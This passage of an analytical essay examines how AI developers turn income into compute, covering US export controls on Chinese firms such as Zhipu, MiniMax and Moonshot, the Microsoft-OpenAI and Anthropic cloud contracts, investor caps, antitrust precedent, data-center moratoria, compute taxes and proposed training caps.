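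Suppose many developers compete for a fixed amount of spending on AI, and one has software that gets twice as much work from each chip. Its cost per unit of work is then half that of its rivals. By Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, it would take about half of the income while using about a third of the chips. No miner is known to have had so large a cost advantage for long. But the result depends on the lead lasting until new chips arrive, and recent leads in AI have been too short for that.

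For AI developers, as for miners, early delivery of hardware can be worth more than a lower price, which is one reason Anthropic paid so much for chips already running at Colossus. Early delivery matters less for AI because better models have kept old chips useful, whereas a mining machine's daily earnings halved about every 11 weeks at Taylor's average rate.

Control of hardware that someone else owns can also disappear quickly. The mining pool GHash.io lost its majority in days because its members could leave at any time. SpaceX cannot take Colossus back that fast, but a developer has a less secure share of compute if most of it is rented under agreements that can end on short notice than if it owns its chips or has them under contract for years.

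In a slump, AI chips have more potential buyers than ASICs do. Prat and Walter noted that if Bitcoin's price collapsed, miners could sell graphics chips to video gamers, but ASICs had no other use. A struggling AI developer can rent its chips to a company with a different AI product. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, it would have trouble finding other users, since few gamers want a data-center chip.

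After 2022 some miners found that their most valuable asset was their electricity supply. Mining ASICs cannot run AI models, but a mining site already has land, a grid connection and a power contract, which can take years to get. In 2024 Core Scientific agreed to host AI chips for CoreWeave, a cloud company that had begun by mining another cryptocurrency with graphics chips. Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene campus, started by mining Bitcoin with power from gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off.

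## Chinese AI companies that have income but cannot freely buy chips

The United States bars Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese developers, so they can't get the best hardware just by having enough money, as Bitcoin miners could. Their revenue grew several-fold in 2026, so they show what a developer does with income that it can't freely spend on those chips.

### The rules in late 2026

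The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules in stages, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese customers. The ban on the newer Blackwell chips remained, and a government memo reaffirmed it in May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

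China's government also limits chip purchases. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the American rules. A Chinese company may therefore need approval from both the American and Chinese governments to buy such chips, and the Chinese government would prefer that it buy Chinese ones.

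Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced American chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also applies to computing power for companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and for foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

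BIS measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, and the limit is 12 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, converts the limit to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. xAI started Colossus with 100,000 H100s. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour each, 750 H100s cost about $18 million a year.

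The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network. A developer might still rent just under the limit in several unconnected data centers. That could help it serve customers, because each copy of a model needs relatively few chips, but a large training run needs all its chips working together.

Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

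### What Zhipu and MiniMax earned and spent

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, and MiniMax are AI developers listed in Hong Kong, so they publish accounts. Zhipu's figures come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, and Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and the table converts them at 6.82 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax's figures come from 卜 (2026), *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*, and Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年* (2026).

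| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $140 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 5-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of sales | $103 million | $96 million |
| Research and development | $312 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted loss | $288 million | $293 million |
| Run rate in August | $1.6 billion | $800 million |

Zhipu's run rate covers only the platform where customers pay to use its models. That platform earned almost as much in August as the whole company did in the first half of the year.

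According to their accounts, Zhipu spent at most $415 million on compute and MiniMax at most $393 million. These figures assume that each company's entire cost of sales and research budget went to compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the same half-year, 11 times the two maximums combined.

Zhipu and MiniMax look a little like Anthropic in early 2025, when it earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Zhipu earned 34 cents and MiniMax 30 cents for each dollar of cost of sales and research. Those costs include salaries, so each company earned more per dollar of compute alone.

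Zhipu was also getting closer to funding its research from its own gross profit, which covered 12 percent of research spending in the first half. If the platform kept its margin of about 25 percent at August's run rate, its gross profit would cover almost two thirds of research spending at the first-half rate.

Zhipu could also raise money easily. In July, it sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), which would cover more than six years of research spending at the first-half rate. The new shares made up only about 4 percent of the company. By the end of August, its share price had fallen about 60 percent from its June peak but was still ten times its January listing price.

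### Delayed models and customers turned away

Moonshot, the private Beijing company behind the Kimi models, publishes no accounts. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that K3 came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little compute.

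Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after releasing K3 because it did not have enough hardware to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Two months earlier, Anthropic had needed compute for its own subscribers and rented all of Colossus 1.

Moonshot now expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the release may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

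These forecasts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who may have reasons to describe the rule as harsh. The rule had been in force for only a week when Zhipu's delay was reported, so it can't explain why the company missed its November date. One of those people partly blamed the delay on American developers' better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4 on November 23, but built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

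Richer Chinese companies are slowing down too. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year before returning to its earlier pace in 2028. Both have large incomes from other businesses, so lack of money is probably not the cause.

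### How income still became compute

Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, serves GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model that costs customers about a tenth as much as GLM-5.2, from a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Huawei's 910B chip is rated at about a third as many operations per second as an H100, and its newer 910C at about four fifths. If Zhipu's chips fall in that range, the cluster is equivalent to 32,000 to 79,000 H100s. That is 6 to 15 percent of the roughly 520,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic was renting from one provider at the two Colossus sites in June.

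The cluster is good evidence that Chinese chips can serve customers at scale, but weaker evidence that they can train the largest models. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports that Xiao Lei, Zhipu's board secretary, said the main question about Chinese chips was now whether they were economical, rather than whether they worked.

Renting chips abroad did more for Moonshot. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for developing K3. Moonshot's own forecast allows a rough estimate of their contribution. If the time needed for a new model were inversely proportional to compute, a doubling from the usual six months to twelve without overseas data centers would mean that they supplied half of Moonshot's compute. If two of the six months did not depend on compute, the other four would have to stretch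 to ten, and the overseas share would be 60 percent.

Some of this access may have been illegal even before November. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of buying servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand. He also said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, disagreed.

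Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, Faisal reports. At late-November rents, that money would pay for about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year, more than seven times the number of B200s the rule allows. Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe, where the same limit applies. It also plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors for training, although a person familiar with its operations said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

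Software made up for some of the missing hardware. Zhipu says its cost of producing each token fell about 80 percent between January and August, so the same money could serve five times as many tokens. It also doubled its average price, so each yuan spent on serving customers should bring in about ten times as much revenue. For all its compute spending, Zhipu reported a 14-fold gain, perhaps because revenue grew faster than training costs. MiniMax's customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, according to Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍* (2026), and its margin still improved.

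Zhipu also chose research that needed less compute. On the company's August earnings call, its founder, Tang Jie, said making models ever larger brought limited gains when compute was scarce. To make GLM-5.3, Zhipu kept the previous model's size and spent a month on further training with longer and harder tasks. The company says the new model completes over 50 percent more coding jobs from start to finish.

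American developers improve their software too, so efficiency narrows the gap only if Chinese companies improve faster or copy the results. They were copying a lot. Faisal reports that Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta since OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. Even nine months is a small gap for companies like Zhipu, which had at most a twentieth of Anthropic's compute budget.

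### A ceiling or a delay?

Export controls could either cap a company's growth or only postpone it, as a variation on the market of 100 chips shows. Suppose Chinese factories make the equivalent of 10 more chips, Chinese buyers spend 20, and everyone else spends 80. In a single market, the Chinese buyers would get 22 of the 110 chips, or 20 percent. If they can buy only domestic chips, they get 10, or 9 percent, and pay 2 for each, while other buyers pay 0.8. If they double their spending, they still get 10 chips and pay 4 for each.

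Over a year or so, the controls limit Chinese developers however much they earn. But the high price also rewards Chinese chip makers for building factories. If they doubled their output to 20 chips, Chinese buyers would have 17 percent of the total. China's own limits on buying from Nvidia also encourage this, since they keep the money in China.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Parekh cites a New York Times report that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort. Alibaba's forecast also implies a delay of a year or two, though the company has reason to tell shareholders that slow growth is temporary.

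The developers' own income could pay for only a small part of a new chip industry. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a factory supplying one gigawatt of AI hardware a year costs about $6 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax together spent at most $0.8 billion on compute in half a year, and much of that did not go to Chinese chip makers. Most of the money would have to come from larger companies and the Chinese government. Even that money may not be enough, because American controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Huang's rule about short bottlenecks depends on manufacturers being able to buy the machines they need.

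Limits on buying chips seem more likely to delay Chinese AI companies than to cap their growth permanently, since Chinese chips are already used to serve paying customers on a large scale. But the difference may matter little to a company trying to keep up, because the industry is growing so fast that it would lose most of its share of compute if it paused for two years.

The companies that can still buy freely may gain from the controls. In the example, shutting out the Chinese buyers lowers the price for everyone else by 12 percent. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers were already approaching American customers in November to replace Chinese ones, and that the rent for a B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, according to one index. AI shares were also falling that month, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the drop in rent.

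### What this suggests about limiting a leader at home

A government that wanted to restrain a leading American developer would have to limit the compute the developer uses as well as the chips it buys. The United States restricted chip sales to China four years before it restricted rental abroad, and Moonshot built K3 in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so a limit on purchases alone would barely affect them. The limits would also have to cover chips from Google and Amazon, which the developer could use if Nvidia stopped selling to it.

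Restraining one leading company would be easier in some ways than restraining all of a country's companies. American rivals could take the chips denied to the leader, so its share of compute would fall but total American compute would not. The leader would also have no government helping it build a separate chip industry. But it would already have a large stock of hardware, which Chinese developers never had, and a limit on new compute would reduce its share only as fast as rivals expanded.

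The leader would also keep its income, and could spend it on researchers and better software. Zhipu, with far less money, cut its cost per token by four fifths in eight months. A developer whose AI does much of its own research could probably gain more, and a hardware limit would slow that research but not stop it. In RAND's simulations, denial policies also did little against a lead that came from self-reinforcing technology.

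## Contracts, charters and proposed laws that limit buying compute

American developers may buy as many chips as they can pay for, but many have signed agreements about where they get compute and who gets a share of their income. Their own charters and a few laws add restrictions, and some people have proposed much stricter ones.

### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, OpenAI ran its computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft got the exclusive right to sell businesses access to OpenAI's models, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that the partnership also entitled Microsoft to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030.

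Under its exclusive hosting agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI could add compute only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build it, however much money OpenAI earned or raised. The two companies have since loosened the terms three times.

| | Who may supply OpenAI's compute | Revenue share | OpenAI's promised purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onward | Microsoft | 20% to Microsoft through 2030 | |
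| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Both companies pay each other | A large Azure contract, amount not announced |
| October 2025 | Anyone | OpenAI pays until experts verify AGI | A further $250 billion of Azure services |
| April 2026 | Anyone | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap | The $250 billion still stands |

Under a right of first refusal, OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before buying it elsewhere. That restricts a buyer less than exclusivity does, but other suppliers may not want to spend months on an offer that Microsoft can match. In the same month, Microsoft approved OpenAI's plan to build some capacity of its own, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025).

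In October 2025, OpenAI gained the freedom to buy compute anywhere and promised to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft. According to Microsoft (2025), the agreement also said that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft's models would have to stay below certain compute thresholds. These thresholds, which did not apply to OpenAI, were well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time, so they probably did not constrain Microsoft in the near term.

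Amazon then planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement (Directions on Microsoft, 2026) but took no legal action. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell the models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026), and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also keeps its license to OpenAI's technology through 2032, which is no longer exclusive.

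### What a revenue share does to the loop

A revenue share leaves a company less money to reinvest in chips, and the company gets even fewer chips if the recipient also buys them. In the market of 100 chips, a leader that spends 60 while its rivals spend 70 gets 46 chips. If it has to give 20 percent of that money to a rival that spends it on chips, the leader spends 48 against its rivals' 82 and gets 37. If the rival paid the money to its shareholders instead, the leader would get 41.

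OpenAI and Microsoft capped the total revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft at $38 billion, according to The Information, though Reuters could not verify the figure (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the saving at $97 billion through 2030, about an eighth of the roughly $750 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute over those years.

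At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI's payments would reach the cap once it had earned $190 billion. OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, so it would finish paying in early 2028 if the count started in 2026 and covered all revenue. It would then keep 20 cents more of every dollar, at a time when its revenue was growing fastest in dollar terms.

Under the older terms, from October 2025, OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue once a panel of experts verified that it had built AGI. A developer with AGI would have the fastest reinvestment loop, so the clause would have ended the payments just when the extra money could have bought the most. The payments now continue whatever OpenAI's technology can do, until they reach the cap or 2030 ends.

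The share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft is small compared with OpenAI's spending on computing. Microsoft earned about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so a 20 percent share would be about $2 billion. This suggests that most of the other roughly $8 billion was payment for computing. In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

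### Anthropic's promise to pay Google the difference

Anthropic's contract with Google, signed in March 2026, commits future income to compute rather than limiting purchases. Anthropic has to spend a minimum amount on Google's cloud by July 2033. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) quotes the draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Contract lawyers call this a true-up. The minimum has grown with each version of the prospectus, from $111.1 billion in September to $114.5 billion in late October and $121.3 billion a week later.

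If Anthropic had used only $90 billion of computing by July 2033, it would owe Google another $31.3 billion and get nothing for it. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, using less computing saves it no money, so any customer who pays more than the small extra cost of serving them is worth having. A developer in that position has a strong reason to cut its prices and keep every chip busy.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon also has a true-up, and its contract with Microsoft sets a minimum regardless of use. Sean (2026) compares the contracts in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

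| | Minimum | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |

The contract minimums average about $34 billion a year. At third-quarter rates, that is roughly 70 percent of what Anthropic has left for compute after its other costs. Anthropic must also spend this money with three particular suppliers, so it could not move the spending to a cheaper one if rents fell.

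The exits in the table would matter most if Anthropic wanted to slow down, but none of them applies if its managers decide that the next model is too dangerous to train. Anthropic would have to keep paying for the chips, though it could use them to serve customers or for safety research, and it might be able to renegotiate. Long contracts therefore make it more expensive for a developer to leave the race for compute than to stay in it. Kahn reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

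Suppliers' loans and investments can also depend on a company's revenue or computing capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request from Google through 2030. Google can delay some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which it has historically exceeded. Another $15 billion from Amazon becomes available in steps of $5 billion, tied to milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic would therefore get more outside finance as its revenue and compute grew, and could lose some of it after a bad year, when it would need the money most.

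Broadcom leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic and offers it $42 billion of notes to cover the rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The notes would let Anthropic use the chips before it had earned the income to pay for them.

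### Limits on what investors can take out

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company that could take outside investment. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

This cap limited what investors could take out, but not how much compute the company could buy. It might even have let a successful company buy more. If a developer has 100 left after its costs and its shareholders would normally take 30, a cap that holds them to 10 leaves the company 90 for chips instead of 70. The nonprofit could ask for the other 20, but its managers might prefer to leave the money in a fast-growing company.

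Before a company has profits, a cap on payouts can limit how much compute it buys. Investors who know that their gains are limited will pay less for shares, so a company that depends on outside finance can afford fewer chips. This mattered much more to OpenAI than the cap's effect on profits, because it has never had a profit to distribute. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut its investment sharply if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of the year. OpenAI removed the cap that October, which made it easier to buy compute, and became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft got about 27 percent, then worth $135 billion, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent.

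*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profit large enough to be a significant fraction of the world's output. Making the promise costs companies little because few expect such profits, but it would bind any company that earned them.

Suppose a windfall clause required companies to give away a fifth of any profit above 1 percent of world output, or about $1 trillion a year. A developer with $1.5 trillion in profit would donate $100 billion. If it rented another $500 billion of computing before the year ended, its profit would fall to the threshold and it would owe nothing. A clause based on profit would therefore encourage developers to put their income into hardware, unless the drafters based it on revenue or limited which costs could be deducted. A donor might accept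 this, because the clause is meant to share the gains eventually, but it would not stop one company from gaining a dominant share of compute first.

### Boards that could refuse to buy

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this status requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite that duty to turn down a profitable compute contract, or to sign one on the argument that a responsible company should stay ahead of less responsible ones. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million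 worth.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares, leaving it less money for chips. There was little sign of this in November, when the company sold its shares above the planned price range and they opened 34 percent above the sale price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

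Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A board they chose could decline to sign new compute contracts, but existing contracts, some of which run to 2036, would still bind it. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little focus on AI safety. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does too.

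OpenAI's 2018 charter had a clause that could have stopped it from buying compute. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Under this promise, OpenAI would have stopped bidding against the other project and might have let it use OpenAI's compute. But OpenAI would have decided whether a rival qualified, and no outsider had a clear right to enforce the promise. The clause would also have concentrated compute in the leading project, whose purchases it did not limit.

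### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is the most obvious tool against a company that buys up a scarce input, but American courts have made it hard to use against a buyer who just pays more. Ross-Simmons, a sawmill in Washington State, accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of overpaying for alder logs to drive Ross-Simmons out of business. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65 percent of the region's alder logs. The Supreme Court ruled for Weyerhaeuser in 2007, holding that a plaintiff must show that the high bids made the buyer sell its products at a loss, and that the buyer was likely to recover the loss later by paying less for its supplies.

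In the market of 100 chips, where rivals spend 70 and each chip is worth 2 to the leader, the leader makes a profit until it has 65 chips, so it could take almost two thirds of the market before its rivals could meet even the first part of the test. A developer whose investors pay for its losses would be easier to accuse, because it may already sell below cost, but its rivals would still have to show that it could recover the money later.

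An older ruling was harsher on reinvestment. In 1945 the judge Learned Hand found that the aluminum maker Alcoa had illegally kept its monopoly, partly because it had repeatedly doubled its capacity before anyone else could enter the market. Hand thought nothing had compelled it to do so. The authorities were more tolerant by 1980, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed its case against the chemical company du Pont, which had used a cost advantage to build enough capacity to meet most of the growth in demand for a white pigment. A developer that reinvested its income in compute because its AI was better would look much more like du Pont than Alcoa.

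Hand also suggested that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 to 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was certainly too little. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A court would also have to decide whether the relevant market was compute or something narrower, such as the newest chips.

Merger review would not catch most purchases either. Companies must notify the American authorities before large acquisitions, but the law exempts goods bought in the ordinary course of business, which would normally include chips from Nvidia. Review would matter if a developer tried to buy a rival to get its data centers. The authorities can also examine suppliers' investments in developers. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), FTC staff noted that cloud companies had required the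 developers they invested in to spend much of the money on the investors' own services, and warned that this could affect other companies' access to compute. The report placed no limits on these arrangements.

Supporters of stronger antitrust enforcement say that once a developer has a dominant share, a court case would take years and come too late. Opponents reply that punishing a company for buying equipment would discourage the investment that lowers prices, and that American rivals and the cloud giants already keep the market competitive. Late 2026 figures make the claim about competition hard to dispute, but it would weaken if two developers held most usable compute by 2028, as Dylan Patel expects.

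### Limits on buildings and power

Governments can also restrict compute through land and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their power use and resumed, with conditions, in 2022. Much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. xAI may have done something similar on a smaller scale when it put turbines for its Memphis site in Mississippi. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency, which makes compute less reliable but doesn't limit how much a company owns.

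In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. Supporters want to protect households from higher electricity bills and give lawmakers time to catch up with the technology. Opponents argue that a moratorium would delay useful services and send the construction, and perhaps the lead in AI, to other countries. The Trump administration has instead ordered federal agencies to issue permits faster. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Reuters reported that some investors worried that data-center construction would slow.

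A moratorium on new data centers would slow every developer's growth, but it would not stop one from gaining compute share. Developers would bid for the data centers already running, and the one that earned the most per chip could outbid the others when their leases ended. Owners of existing sites, such as Amazon and SpaceX, would collect higher rents, so a moratorium would protect them better than it would protect the public from a dominant developer.

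### Taxes on compute and on AI output

American tax law currently encourages developers to buy hardware. Since a 2025 change, a company can deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in its first year of use. A developer with a taxable profit of $10 billion would owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax if it kept the money or paid it to shareholders, but could owe nothing if it spent it all on chips.

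In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and distribute it to the public. Like Microsoft's revenue share, it would leave less money to reinvest in compute. At Anthropic's October run rate it would take about $2.4 billion a year, or 4 percent of what the company had available for compute. A tax that small would share some of the gains without changing which companies could afford chips.

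While chips were scarce, a tax on compute itself would lower chip makers' revenue without changing each buyer's share of the chips. Suppose a government took a fifth of all spending on chips in the example where the leader spends 60 and its rivals spend 70. Buyers would still spend 130 and get 100 chips, with 46 going to the leader, but the chip makers would receive 104 instead of 130. Over several years, lower earnings might lead them to build fewer factories, which would leave everyone with less compute but the same shares.

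To reduce the leader's share, the tax would have to rise with size. If a buyer paid double for every chip after its thirtieth, the leader's 60 would get it about 40 chips. The main difficulty would be enforcement, because a developer could rent from several cloud companies or ask an investor to buy the chips. The government would therefore have to tax the company that used the compute. Opponents would also point out that a foreign developer would pay no such tax.

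### Proposed caps on compute

Some existing laws set thresholds based on the compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. Developers above these thresholds have to meet requirements such as publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents. Neither law limits how much compute a developer can use for training or how many chips it can own.

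*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the compute used to train an AI system at 10^27 operations and the speed at which one runs at 10^20 operations a second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the speed cap equals about 100,000 H100s. The compute that Anthropic rented at the two Colossus sites in June 2026 could reach the training cap in about three weeks at its full rated speed.

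These caps apply to each system, so a developer could keep buying chips to run more copies, but the reinvestment loop would be weaker. By Epoch AI's formula, if a developer already at the training cap doubled its compute, its output would only double instead of quadrupling, and the extra copies would sell for less as their number grew. Better software would still improve models under the cap, so the cap's effect would fade over time.

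The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposed a treaty that would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, and would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. This would end the reinvestment loop for the leading developers, because they could no longer use added compute to train better models. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, so that developers couldn't get around the cap by improving their software.

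Supporters of caps think a few more years of scaling could produce systems nobody can control, and that compute is the easiest part of AI to regulate because few companies can make advanced chips. Opponents object that the public would lose medical and economic benefits, and that a country that capped its developers would fall behind one that did not. The second objection is strong against a cap in one country but weaker against a treaty that includes China. Enforcing a cap or treaty would require records of who uses which chips. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. As of December 2026, neither Aguirre's caps nor the institute's treaty was in force anywhere.

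The main American agreement of 2026 does not restrict how much compute a company may buy, rent or sell. On September 29, six companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

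The signatories would have trouble adding such a limit by themselves. American antitrust law generally forbids competing buyers to agree on how much they will purchase, because cartels use such agreements to push down suppliers' prices. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised one another to buy fewer chips for the sake of safety, Nvidia could accuse them of fixing the market for its chips. Anthropic prefers to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, which would therefore probably require a law, or at least an explicit exemption from antitrust law.
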